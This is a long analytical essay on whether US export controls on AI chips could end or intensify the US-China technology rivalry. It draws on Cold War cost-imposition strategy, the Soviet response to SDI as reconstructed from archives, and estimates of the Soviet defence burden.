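# Can pressure on compute and chips end a technology rivalry, or does it intensify one?

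## How outside pressure might end a technology rivalry

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China. These rules forbid the sale of listed goods to certain buyers or require a licence for it. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of the compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Some strategists hope the controls will end the rivalry over AI as well as slow China down. They believe the United States ended the Cold War by making competition too costly for the Soviet Union, and that a chip shortage could work in much the same way. Others expect the controls to intensify the rivalry, with China's leaders spending more, relying less on foreign suppliers and taking fewer precautions in order to catch up.

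Washington has not settled how hard to press China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, written by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds and published in December 2026, says American technology controls are at a crossroads between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement on chips and compute. It puts recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that help build their own successors, at the center of the debate. Two months earlier, Salib (2026) proposed in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the United States use pressure to reach a deal rather than to win. He argued that China will not agree to slow AI development under a deal that leaves it permanently second, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

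US officials often make the Cold War comparison too. According to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, congressional testimony from a Washington think tank, the Trump and Biden administrations both likened the AI competition to the space race with the Soviet Union, although today's is larger and has different dynamics. On a panel in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Kyle Chan thought the word "race" oversimplified the subject, and David Edelman suspected that in the United States it served partly to rationalise policy after the fact.

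"Rivalry" is a safer term than "race" because a rivalry can continue after any number of races have ended. A rivalry is a long competition in which two states each treat the other as the main threat and plan against it. In a technology rivalry, both expect command of a particular technology to decide much of the contest.

### Four endings

In *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers*, the strategist Thomas Mahnken (2017) contrasts three rivalries. The Anglo-American rivalry ended amicably, the Anglo-German rivalry led to war, and the American-Soviet rivalry produced fighting at the edges and an armed peace at the centre.

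Short of war, pressure might bring a rivalry to a close in four ways:

- One side collapses, as the Soviet Union did in 1991.
- One side chooses retrenchment, a deliberate cut in military effort and foreign commitments, and survives as a state.
- The two sides negotiate a settlement that limits the competition for both.
- The follower drops out of one technology while the rivalry goes on everywhere else.

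A country can quietly decline to compete in one area of a rivalry. Kenneth Ekman, then an American air force colonel, gave the example of submarines in *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China* (2015). The United States had a large undersea advantage that would matter greatly in a war with China, yet China was making no major investment in hunting American submarines. That choice did not end the rivalry between the two countries. Ekman saw a similar decision not to compete in the Soviet reaction to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence research programme that President Reagan announced in 1983.

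The endings also differ in what they require of the losing side's leaders. Retrenchment normally follows exhaustion, when leaders judge that they can no longer sustain the competition and change policy. A settlement can come sooner, if both governments merely prefer a deal to another decade of spending. Hardening prevents all of these endings, because the rival responds to pressure by investing more, seeking self-reliance or retaliating.

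### Making the rival spend more

Much of this thinking comes from Andrew Marshall, who in 1968 became director of strategic studies at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. According to Andre's *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (1990), Marshall drew on research into how organisations behave and on the business strategy that Harvard Business School was then developing. In April 1972 he published *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*. Its summary, also published in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), starts from the premise that the arms competition would continue whatever came of the arms control talks then under way. Because both sides had limited resources, Marshall argued, American planners should look for fields in which the United States had an advantage, steer the competition towards them,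 and where possible push the Soviets into spending more there, which would leave Moscow less money for weapons that threatened Americans more. He also worried that rising costs might price the United States out of the competition.

A state following a cost-imposing strategy tries to make its rival spend more, relative to the rival's means, than it spends itself. Marshall expected the competition to be essentially endless, so he saw this as a way to compete well, with no promise that the rivalry would end. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, made the approach official in 1986, when he announced that competitive strategies would be a major theme of his department.

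American bombers are the standard example of imposing costs on a rival. In January 1966 Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, argued for buying them partly because of the costs they would impose on the Soviet Union. Ekman counts more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least 15 major types of aircraft that the Soviets fielded in response, many of the aircraft useful only as interceptors. One appraisal he cites put Soviet spending on the missiles alone at $120 billion, for a border of 12,000 miles. According to Foreign Policy (2012), Andrew Krepinevich and two colleagues at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments similarly held that a later bomber, the B-1, drew Soviet money into air defence "at the expense of offensive capabilities".

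Balzer (2024) traces the explanation for Moscow's ready response to Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus, who saw that the German invasion had left Soviet leaders inclined to invest heavily in defending their territory. The Soviet Union also had a separate air defence service with a leading place in its military, which the United States did not. These conditions made the response easy to predict, but they also weaken the example as proof, because the Soviet Union would probably have bought many missiles anyway. The $120 billion is a total, and only the part that the bombers added should count.

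The reckoning itself is a comparison of shares. A move pays if

added cost to the rival ÷ the rival's output > added cost to the mover ÷ the mover's output.

In a hypothetical case, a state with a yearly output of $20 trillion spends an extra $20 billion a year on bombers, or 0.1 percent of its output. Its rival, with an output of $10 trillion, responds with an extra $15 billion of air defence, or 0.15 percent. Although the first state spends more dollars, the rival gives up a larger share of its output, so the move works in the first state's favour. If the rival could respond for $8 billion, or 0.08 percent, the first state would bear the larger burden. The break-even point is a response of $10 billion, half the first state's spending, because the rival's economy is half the size.

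Forcing a rival to spend more gets harder as its economy grows. Against an economy of equal size, a country must draw out more than a dollar of spending for every dollar it spends itself. Ekman's figures for 2012 put American defence spending at $646 billion, or 4.2 percent of output, and China's at about $180 billion, or roughly 2 percent. They imply that China's economy was about three-fifths the size of the American one, so the United States would break even if each extra dollar it spent drew out about 60 cents from China. China also spent about half as large a share of its output on defence, which left it more room to absorb an increase. Ekman notes that only about 35 percent of the American budget went to forces suitable for a conflict with China, which narrows the difference in burden but does not change the break-even point.

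Such calculations have limits. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Ekman cites, observed that costs are easy to count within one narrow contest, such as bombers against missiles, but the strategy is meant to affect what the rival does outside that contest. If the calculation includes everything, it becomes the question of which overall strategy is best. Comparing shares also ignores what the rival gets for its money, which matters a good deal for chips.

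### Denial, and why chip controls are mostly that

Denial means keeping a rival from obtaining a technology, rather than making it spend more. (Mahnken uses the word in a military sense, to mean convincing a rival that it cannot achieve its aims by force.) The United States and its allies used denial against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom).

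The chip controls are mainly meant to leave Chinese laboratories with fewer and worse chips, and they would do that even if China spent no more money. But they also raise China's costs. A buyer who cannot order the best chip pays a smuggler's premium, uses more of a weaker chip and more electricity, or helps to pay for a domestic industry. Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, makes this effect central to how the controls could succeed. He writes that the goal is "to raise the barriers to entry", not to achieve a perfect embargo. Training the model behind ChatGPT took about 25,000 graphics processors in 2023, and by 2030 a single leading model might need millions. Smuggled, downgraded and Chinese-made chips can together meet the smaller requirement but would not meet the larger one. If that is right, China would probably drop out of the contest for the most advanced models,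 while the rest of the rivalry continued.

American bombers led the Soviet Union to spend money on interceptors, which suited the United States because interceptors had little other use. Denying China chips leads it to spend money on a chip industry, which would be useful for nearly everything and would deprive the United States of export controls as a means of pressure. A strategist who counts China's spending on chip factories as a cost imposed on China may be counting money that helps it get around the controls.

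### The security dilemma

Steps that one state takes to make itself safer often make its rival less safe. The rival responds with its own, the first state takes them as evidence of the hostility it had feared, and both end up spending more without gaining security. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can start without an aggressor. Ekman describes a case that began as a sensible competitive move. In the mid-1960s, McNamara chose to put several separately aimed warheads on each American missile to counter the missile defences he expected the Soviets to build. The new warheads gave each side a reason to strike first in a crisis, and undoing that took more than thirty years.

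Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the United States and China were evenly matched, each would have good reason to keep pushing ahead with AI whatever the dangers. He thought export controls could give American developers a lead, and that if it were two years, they might spend six months of it on safety. China, however, may see the same lead as a threat to which it must respond.

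### The chain the hopeful argument needs

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the most ambitious recent statement of the hope that outside pressure could end a technology rivalry. He proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would turn its lead into military superiority and offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to a widening circle of countries that supported it. Isolated adversaries would eventually do best to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits", and the result might be an "eternal 1991". Amodei called this his current guess and expected it to be very difficult. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described blocking chips and chip-making tools as perhaps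 the most important single action available. The physicist Max Tegmark replied to the entente proposal in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling it fundamentally flawed and against American security interests.

The argument that outside pressure could end a rivalry is older than AI. In August 1982 William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, sent the president a CIA report on Soviet economic trouble. According to his memo, Western credit, goods, food and technology had helped Moscow keep its spending priorities, and withholding them would add to the pressure to move resources from arms to civilian uses. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, reproduces the memo. Several steps lie between withholding Western support and a shift in Soviet spending, and each could fail.

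For outside pressure to have an effect, the rival must want something that it is short of and cannot easily replace. Schelling warned that small differences in how much a rival wants a capability can produce large differences in how it reacts, and China's indifference to American submarines shows that a rival may not react at all. A rival may also find another route. Harithas points out that China came to lead in electric cars without ever mastering the petrol engine.

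**Leaders see that the pressure is doing harm.** They may not, especially in a state where officials report what their superiors want to hear. When Soviet planners measured glass output by area, factories met their targets by making the glass thinner, and more of it broke. Leaders who rely on such figures can believe the year was good when the pressure was in fact doing harm.

One step toward ending a rivalry is for leaders to blame the competition rather than the enemy. A leader who concludes "this contest is ruining us" has a reason to leave it, while one who concludes "the Americans are ruining us" has a reason to fight harder, even if both face the same facts. Ekman draws here on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that leaders interpret events in light of whatever already concerns them most when they make a decision. Sanctions and embargoes are poorly suited to this step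 because the enemy visibly imposes them. Soviet leaders, by contrast, saw the cost of air defence as a result of their own caution.

**An acceptable way out exists.** The 2026 US National Defense Strategy offers "a decent peace" that China could "accept and live under". Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object that the claim lacks substance and that Washington cannot decide for China whether such a peace exists. Salib's more conciliatory argument about permanent second place raises the same problem. Amodei's offer of shared benefits is materially generous, but he also hopes that AI will tilt the world towards democracy and help dissidents against repressive governments, which would give the Chinese Communist Party a reason to refuse.

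For outside pressure to end a rivalry, a rival's leaders must leave the competition and stay out. Leaders who want to leave still have to win over the armed forces and ministries that depend on it. They may also want only a pause. In November 1987 Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, wrote to Reagan that Soviet leaders needed a "prolonged breathing space" to modernise, and that they planned to use their recovered strength to extend Soviet power abroad.

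Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have. All five then succeed about a third of the time. Retrenchment and settlement each require roughly all five steps, though settlement requires less remorse and more bargaining. Dropping out of one technology requires much less. Leaders must notice that the field has become too expensive and spend the money elsewhere, which they can do while still hating the enemy. A collapse doesn't require anyone to decide to concede, so the state applying the pressure cannot choose when it happens or who holds the weapons afterwards.

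## What Soviet documents show about the response to the American buildup

Whether American pressure made Moscow give way depends on what a small group of Soviet leaders believed. Historians can now read much of what those leaders and their staffs wrote at the time. These documents are fairly good evidence on whether American weapons programmes led Moscow to spend more, but weaker evidence on whether it made concessions because it feared a contest it could not afford.

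### The case that pressure won

On 17 January 1983 Reagan approved National Security Decision Directive 75 (NSDD-75), a secret policy towards the Soviet Union. Richard Pipes, a historian on the National Security Council staff, drafted it, according to the State Department's official history. The text, now public as the White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983), committed the United States to resist Soviet expansion, put pressure on the system at home and negotiate on terms of strict reciprocity. Its economic policy was to avoid making Moscow's choices about resources too easy, "so as not to dilute pressures for structural change in the Soviet system". It also called for a longer CoCom list and for controls on oil and gas equipment.

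The Pentagon's budget almost doubled between 1980 and 1985, according to International School History's *John Lewis Gaddis on Reagan and Gorbachev*, though inflation accounts for part of the rise. SDI came two months after the directive. Gaddis, a leading Cold War historian, argues in a passage reposted by the blog wiser today (2008) that Reagan meant SDI to hasten the Soviet Union's disintegration. SDI exploited Soviet backwardness in computing, where the Russians knew they could not keep up.

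Advocates of this view can accept that Soviet weakness predated Reagan. American Heritage's *Reagan Outfoxes the Soviet Union* (2026) presents a version in which the Soviet economy was already running short of resources, and enough pressure would force the Kremlin to choose between its empire and its problems at home. Weinberger recalled a strategy of "economic warfare" that used American technology against Soviet weakness. Some Soviet insiders agree that it worked, including Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, who called American policy in the 1980s a catalyst for the collapse.

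Gorbachev's own words are the best evidence for this argument. A few days before leaving to meet Reagan at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, he told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that failure would draw the Soviet Union into "an arms race that is beyond our strength." The country would lose, he said, because it was already at the limit of its possibilities. Holloway quotes these remarks in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* from notes taken by Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev. In an excerpt from *Der Spiegel* that National Review reprinted, Gorbachev tells the Politburo on 8 October that the arms race is overloading the economy and that a second one would finish them.

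The summit broke down over SDI. On 14 October, two days after it ended, Gorbachev said on television that Washington wanted to "bleed the Soviet Union white economically" (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Speech Blames U.S. for Cost of Arms Race*). In private that day, according to the working notes of the Politburo (1986), he said the Americans believed they could "exhaust us economically via arms race" and so turn the Soviet people against their leaders.

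Gorbachev's October remarks before the summit count for more than those he made after it, because he was speaking behind closed doors about his own side's limits. But he was also trying to win sceptical colleagues over to large concessions, and an alarming forecast helped him do it. After the summit he called the American hope of exhausting the USSR an illusion, and he told his colleagues to leave defence allocations alone. That accusation was already familiar. On 29 August an economist had written in *Pravda* that the American arms industry hoped to wear out the USSR economically (translated in JPRS's *Worldwide Report*, 1986, a US government digest of the foreign press).

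NSDD-75 is also more cautious than its reputation suggests. It justified higher defence spending mainly as a way to show Moscow American resolve and staying power. The economic pressure was to come from withholding Western help, and the directive described a rapid breakthrough as unlikely. By November 1983, Reagan's senior advisers were more cautious still. Leffler (2018), a Cold War historian, cites an account by Jack Matlock, who succeeded Pipes, of a breakfast meeting that month. Nobody there argued for trying to bring the Soviet Union down, and those present thought that exploiting its troubles would only stiffen its resistance to change. Weinberger attended, so his later memory of economic warfare reflects the views of at most part of the administration. Pressure can work even when the people applying it disagree about its purpose, so Soviet evidence is needed to judge whether it worked.

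### What Moscow approved in July 1985

Vitalii Kataev, an engineer by training, advised the Central Committee's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990 and kept copies of official papers along with his own notes. They are now at the Hoover Institution in California. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses them to reconstruct how the Soviet Union responded to SDI.

The Soviet Union did very little for about two years in response to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Soviet leaders condemned the speech announcing it at once, but the commission that coordinated weapons work held some 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983 and discussed nothing related to the plan. A panel under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov studied lasers and other directed-energy weapons, which were supposed to be central to SDI, and judged that even prototypes were unlikely before about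 2000.

The ministries and design bureaus that built Soviet weapons were more enthusiastic, because an American programme helped them argue for funding their own. The Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved their proposals on 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office. Zubok points out in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that Gorbachev, as a party secretary from a farming region, had never dealt with nuclear issues, and that Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister who had shared control of them, had died in December 1984.

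The decision created two large programmes:

- **D-20** covered ground-based defence, under the Ministry of Radio Industry. Its core was the A-135 system around Moscow. It also included S-550, a movable system to protect especially important sites, and Sambo, which was apparently meant to destroy warheads with metal rods just before they reached a missile silo.
- **SK-1000** covered space, under the Ministry of General Machine Building. It included the Skif laser satellite, the Kaskad orbiting interceptors, space mines and a ground-launched anti-satellite weapon called Naryad-V.

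The two programmes were meant to have the technical base ready by 1995 in case a layered missile defence proved necessary. Neither committed the country to deploying anything.

As with the American bombers, only the Soviet spending that SDI added should count as a success for a cost-imposing strategy. Podvig finds that very little of the spending on the Soviet counterpart was new. The government had first approved A-135 and its successor in 1978, and Skif and Kaskad dated from 1976. SK-1000 also took in nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite then under way, including the Energiya-Buran heavy launcher and the Mir space station, probably because the anti-SDI label gave them more reliable access to money. Most of the projects never got beyond research on paper, and those that did were among the cheapest. Podvig concludes that the effort is unlikely to have put any measurable stress on the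 Soviet economy.

He considers estimates of what Soviet weapons cost very unreliable, so he judges the scale of a programme mainly by flight tests and deployed hardware. As he acknowledges, this method would miss some of the cost of laboratories and scarce engineers. Still, a programme large enough to break an economy should have left more hardware than this one did.

Skif shows how quickly the enthusiasm faded. Its builders had no laser suitable for use in space, so in 1984 they turned to a demonstration craft, Skif-D. The July 1985 decision ordered a flight as early as 1986 of Skif-DM, which was little more than a mock-up. The builders had largely finished it by the autumn of 1986, but by then the project had become an embarrassment, because Gorbachev was asking the Americans to keep such tests out of space. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments in which the craft would have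 released targets and tracked them with radar and laser. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 the new Energiya rocket worked well, but a software error in the spacecraft's guidance system kept Skif-DM from reaching orbit. Work on its successor had stopped by September. No one formally ended the project, as Soviet programmes that lost political support commonly just ran out of resources.

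### From copying SDI to defeating it

At Reykjavik the Soviet side offered to halve strategic weapons and to remove medium-range missiles from Europe. In return it wanted both countries to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, for ten years, and to confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory. Reagan would not accept the limits on SDI, and Gorbachev would not agree to any part of his package separately.

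Soviet leaders began looking for a cheaper answer at once. On 14 October the Politburo asked for proposals to speed up work on countermeasures against an American defence, especially its space-based part. A week later the foreign ministry's spokesman said in *Pravda* that the Soviet Union did not intend to build its own SDI, and that its response would be fitting rather than analogous. Skif-DM was then being readied for launch and SK-1000 had not been cancelled, so the statement described the direction of policy more accurately than it did the ministries' current work.

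The result was what Podvig calls the asymmetric response. Officials presented two programmes to the Defence Council in July 1987, and the party and government approved them shortly afterwards. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") was meant to help Soviet missiles get through a defence. A defence works best in the boost phase, the first minutes of flight, when a missile's engine burns brightly and all its warheads are still on board. Soviet engineers therefore planned engines that would burn out sooner, heat-absorbing coatings, and missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. In one study, the large SS-18 missile had eight separate second stages, so that a single target would split into many while the defence was still aiming at it. Decoys and manoeuvring warheads would make interception harder during the rest of the flight. The second programme, Kontseptsiya-R, was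 for attacking the American satellites.

Most of these countermeasures used proven technology. Soviet estimates put Kontseptsiya-R at about 5 percent of the cost of D-20 and less than 1 percent of the cost of SK-1000. These figures somewhat understate its relative cost, because SK-1000 contained most of the Soviet space programme and the estimate leaves out the missile improvements in Protivodeystviye. Even so, they suggest that SDI was a poor way to impose costs on the Soviet Union. If the United States had to build a working shield in orbit and the Soviet Union could counter it with modified missiles and a few anti-satellite weapons, the United States would have borne the heavier burden. Neither side tested this, because the United States deployed no such shield and Moscow kept its missile countermeasures as contingency plans.

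Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to go ahead with arms cuts. They had insisted on limiting SDI because they feared that even an imperfect defence would make deep cuts in their own missiles dangerous. In his account, they no longer needed the limits once they believed they could defeat SDI cheaply. At the Washington summit of December 1987, the Soviet side effectively dropped the issue, and the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles.

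Gorbachev agreed on 28 February 1987 to separate the medium-range missiles from the dispute over SDI, but the Defence Council did not see the countermeasure programmes until July, which makes it harder to attribute his decision to them. Podvig's footnotes show, however, that some of the core projects began in 1984 or earlier, and that a memorandum dated 27 January 1987 already listed specific countermeasures and compared what Soviet forces would need under four scenarios, among them an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Soviet leaders may well have been confident before the formal approval. It is harder to tell whether that confidence caused the February decision or only made it easier to defend to the generals. Gorbachev did need to persuade them. In December 1986 he complained that they were "hissing among themselves", according to the summaries of Politburo records published by the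 National Security Archive (2006).

At Reykjavik, the Soviet Union offered enormous cuts and asked for limits on SDI in exchange. Supporters of pressure can read this as an attempt to trade missiles to get rid of a programme Moscow could not match. Podvig finds no sign in the Soviet documents that Moscow ever considered such a trade. In his reading, Soviet leaders wanted the cuts for their own sake and thought limits on missile defence were needed to make them safe. Document 1 in Holloway's collection, a long background paper for the summit, supports him. It says that reducing Soviet missiles while the United States built a space defence would help the Americans gain a decisive advantage and lead to an uncontrolled arms race. But either motive would have produced much the same offer, so the offer alone cannot show which one Gorbachev had.

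The effect of SDI on the talks is clearer. On 14 October, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the talks had come very close to success but had failed over SDI. By 30 October he was ready to accept SDI tests in the air and at sites on the ground, though not in space. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, considered this a serious concession. But the opportunity for a settlement had passed, and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan. American pressure may have helped bring Gorbachev to Reykjavik, but SDI, the form that pressure took, also helped prevent a settlement there.

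The Soviet response also left weapons behind. One project that survived the cuts was Albatros, a missile whose warhead would glide through the atmosphere to avoid missile defences. Its designers had lacked a missile to build, and SDI gave them a reason for one. The missile was cancelled in 1989, but engineers flew the glide vehicle twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to a later American defence plan and put a descendant, Avangard, into service in 2019. The foreign ministry tried several times to cancel an anti-satellite system, IS-MU, but it survived because the industry argued that the country would need it against American satellites. It entered service in April 1991, eight months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

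### What the participants said afterwards

In *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein had judged the American buildup more harshly than Podvig did. They argued that it prolonged the conflict, which they said ended because of Gorbachev's persistent search for an accommodation with the West.

Some evidence from the early 1980s suggests that American pressure intensified the rivalry. When American medium-range missiles began to arrive in Western Europe in late 1983, Moscow broke off arms talks, resumed its own deployments and moved missile submarines closer to the American coast, according to History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?*. In late 1984, it included a 45 percent rise in military spending in the next five-year plan. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington,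 said that Reagan's hard line had strengthened the officials in Moscow who wanted an equally hard line. During a NATO exercise in November 1983, Soviet commanders who suspected it was cover for a real attack put some nuclear forces on alert, though historians still argue over how close this came to war.

Gorbachev's advisers insisted that the buildup did not influence them. Asked whether the hard line had made Moscow more conciliatory, Aleksandr Yakovlev answered, "It played no role. None." Georgy Arbatov called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said the changes had developed inside the country. Chernyaev thought that American rhetoric and weapons had perhaps played no role at all. Gorbachev himself said in 1999 that he had not been afraid of SDI, because his experts thought it unworkable and knew how to neutralise it.

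Leffler accepts most of this but emphasizes reassurance instead of the buildup. He argues that Reagan's willingness to talk and evident horror of nuclear war reassured Gorbachev that he could cut arms without endangering his country. In March 1985, at the funeral of Gorbachev's predecessor, Secretary of State George Shultz passed on a personal message that Reagan was ready to work with him. Reagan told his staff not to make Gorbachev "eat crow" and wanted no talk of winners and losers. At the end of the Reykjavik talks, he asked Gorbachev to accept SDI testing as a personal favour. Gorbachev refused, but Chernyaev believed that this was when Gorbachev became convinced he and Reagan would reach an agreement. Gorbachev wanted to lower military spending so that he could revive socialism, and for that he needed an American partner who would keep his promises.

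Leffler's account explains why the Cold War ended when it did, which the pressure argument has trouble doing. American strength and Soviet economic weakness had both been present at other times without ending it, but this was the first time that a willing partner in Washington and a reformer in Moscow held power together. However, his account relies on Reagan's toughness more than his ranking of causes implies. He says that Reagan could win support at home for a deal because Americans trusted his record of hostility to communism, and a president without that record might have offered the same terms and failed to win Senate approval. He also concedes that many Soviet officials and officers have credited SDI with winning the Cold War.

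### Why the denials need checking

Officials who make concessions have good reasons to say that nobody forced them. Yakovlev and Arbatov had championed reform, and the claim that Reagan compelled it makes their life's work look like a surrender. Records from the time show the same tendency. At the Politburo meeting of 14 October 1986, Yegor Ligachev told his colleagues that they had made their compromise proposals out of a genuine desire for disarmament, not because of American pressure. He had no foreign audience there. He was settling what the party would say in public, and perhaps what its leaders would tell themselves.

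Chernyaev's testimony is the most telling because it can be compared with his own notes. Years later, he doubted that American military power had played any role in Soviet decisions. But in his notes from the week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev says that the main goal is to prevent another stage of the arms race, because the country would lose it. The notes deserve more trust than his later recollections because he made them at the time. The History News Network article goes too far in claiming that no evidence for the pressure argument has emerged from Soviet sources.

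Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, a deputy foreign minister at the time, is quoted on both sides of the debate. Leffler quotes him as saying that Moscow very soon realised SDI was an impractical fantasy. According to *American Heritage*, he told a conference at Princeton that programmes such as SDI had speeded the Soviet decline. Both statements can be true, because a missile defence that never works can still alarm a rival government for a year or two, strengthen its arms makers' case and remind its leaders how far behind they are.

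That last effect is the strongest remaining part of the case for pressure. The summit paper that Holloway translates directly addressed why the Soviet Union lagged in missile defence. It estimated the gap in research on space-based systems at four to five years, and attributed it to poorer optics, sensors, gyroscopes and small high-performance computers, as well as a shortage of equipment for making complex parts. Even under a near-total ban on nuclear tests, it said, the United States would keep an advantage from its more powerful computers. It justified keeping the ABM Treaty as a way to delay the American system and gain time for similar Soviet work and for countermeasures. It also predicted that no defence could stop every warhead. It put the theoretical best at about 99 percent, some time between 2010 and 2020, which would still let through 100 warheads in a hypothetical attack by 10,000.

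Soviet leaders could thus be confident of defeating SDI and still worry about the gap in electronics that it revealed. That gap reached far beyond missile defence, and no cheap countermeasure would close it. Podvig's findings contradict the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union or forced it to disarm. They don't rule out a weaker claim, that American technology showed Soviet leaders what another twenty years of competition would be like. But if pressure worked that way, much of it came from the growth of Western industry, which would have happened under any president. Leffler cites research by Chris Miller finding that Gorbachev and his advisers learned more from the economic success of Japan and China than from anything happening in the United States.

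### How far the papers reach

The archives are better evidence of when things happened than of why. They can show that the Soviet negotiating position barely moved between 1983 and the return to talks, or that Skif was already eight years old when Reagan's programme became official, which rules out some accounts of the Soviet response. The Kataev papers come from a department that dealt with the defence industry and arms control, so they record programmes, schedules and specifications in detail but give only indirect evidence of the general secretary's thinking. Holloway cannot say for certain which agency wrote the main briefing paper for Reykjavik or exactly how the documents fit together. The Politburo record consists of working notes from meetings where members competed to praise their leader. The fullest account of Gorbachev's fears is by an adviser who shared his aims.

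A lack of documents on a subject is also weak evidence that Soviet leaders were unconcerned about it. Podvig finds that shifting resources from arms to civilian uses did not become prominent in defence officials' discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. That shows when the bureaucracy took up the subject, but Gorbachev was telling the Politburo by October 1986 that the arms race was overloading the economy. Podvig also accepts that the burden of military spending greatly worried the leadership.

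Even a perfect record might not show why Gorbachev sought arms cuts, because he had several motives for them. The National Security Archive (2016) shows that when he proposed in January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, many American officials took the plan for propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it. Gorbachev also wanted money for civilian industry, feared nuclear war and wished to be a statesman whom the West admired. He may not have known himself which of these motives he needed to pursue the cuts.

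American pressure was heavy throughout the years from 1983 to 1987, but the Soviet response went from walking out of talks, to copying SDI, to signing a treaty. Since the pressure changed much less than the response, the change in Moscow's leadership probably mattered more. But that change was itself partly a response to decline. Gorbachev's colleagues knew before they chose him that the system was faltering. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, quoted in Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, also place the beginnings of retrenchment before 1985, so pressure may have had some effect before Gorbachev came to power.

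## What economic data show about the Soviet defence burden

When Gorbachev told the Politburo in October 1986 that the country was already at the limit of its possibilities, he was also trying to win an argument. Economic data can test his claim independently of his motives. If the Soviet Union was nearing exhaustion, its defence burden, meaning military spending as a share of national output, should have been heavy, rising and holding back the economy. The data show a heavy burden, but they show much less clearly that it caused the economy's problems, and the worst of the crisis came after Moscow had begun to cut military spending.

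### Counting a hidden budget

The Soviet government published a defence budget every year, but the figure was useless as a measure of military spending. Through the 1970s it stood at 17 or 18 billion rubles, which in 1980 came to 2.8 percent of output. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls it "a transparent lie". Two former officials of the commission that coordinated the arms industry later explained that the government booked weapons purchases and military research as spending on the national economy, so the published figure covered little beyond the running costs of the forces.

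The CIA therefore made its own estimate of Soviet defence spending. Its analysts used intelligence to estimate how many tanks, submarines and soldiers the Soviet Union bought or kept each year, priced them in dollars, and added up the costs. They then converted the dollars to rubles, using real ruble prices where they knew them and estimated conversion rates elsewhere.

The conversion from dollars to rubles was the weak point. Suppose the Soviet Union buys 1,000 tanks that would cost $1 million each in the United States, and analysts think a Soviet factory can produce a dollar's worth of tank for 40 kopecks. The bill is 400 million rubles. If they later learn that the true figure is 80 kopecks, the bill doubles for the same number of tanks. Something similar happened in 1976, when the CIA raised its estimate of the burden from less than 8 percent of output to between 11 and 13 percent. According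 to Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, about 90 percent of the increase in rubles came from revised information about prices and costs. The revision meant that the forces facing NATO were using a much larger share of Soviet output than Washington had thought, not that those forces had grown.

The revision damaged confidence in the CIA's estimates. William Lee, a former CIA employee, and the economist Steven Rosefielde argued that the agency had missed the rising quality and cost of new Soviet weapons. Franklyn Holzman objected to the dollar totals, and Rush Greenslade, the CIA's own leading expert on the Soviet economy, shared some of that unease. Greenslade pointed out in *The Many Burdens of Defense in the Soviet Union*, written when the official estimate was still about 8 percent, that Soviet conscripts earned very little, so pricing them at American pay rates greatly inflated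 what they cost Moscow.

Outsiders without secret data had to work from Soviet publications. Lee took the output of the machine-building industry, subtracted the known civilian uses and treated the remainder as arms. Dmitri Steinberg tried to reconstruct money flows that he believed the national accounts concealed. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) started from the published budget and added parts of other budget lines. Harrison sets the results for 1980 side by side:

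| Estimate | Share of Soviet output, 1980 |
|---|---|
| Published Soviet budget | 2.8% |
| SIPRI | 7.9% |
| Soviet figures on the basis released in 1989 | 7.9% |
| Steinberg | 13.1% |
| CIA | 15.2% |
| Lee | 15.0–17.1% |
| DIA | 15.5–17.3% |

Harrison also had a photocopied report, dated January 1981, that gives far higher figures than any of these. A colleague had received it unsolicited a decade later, and Harrison could not be sure it was genuine.

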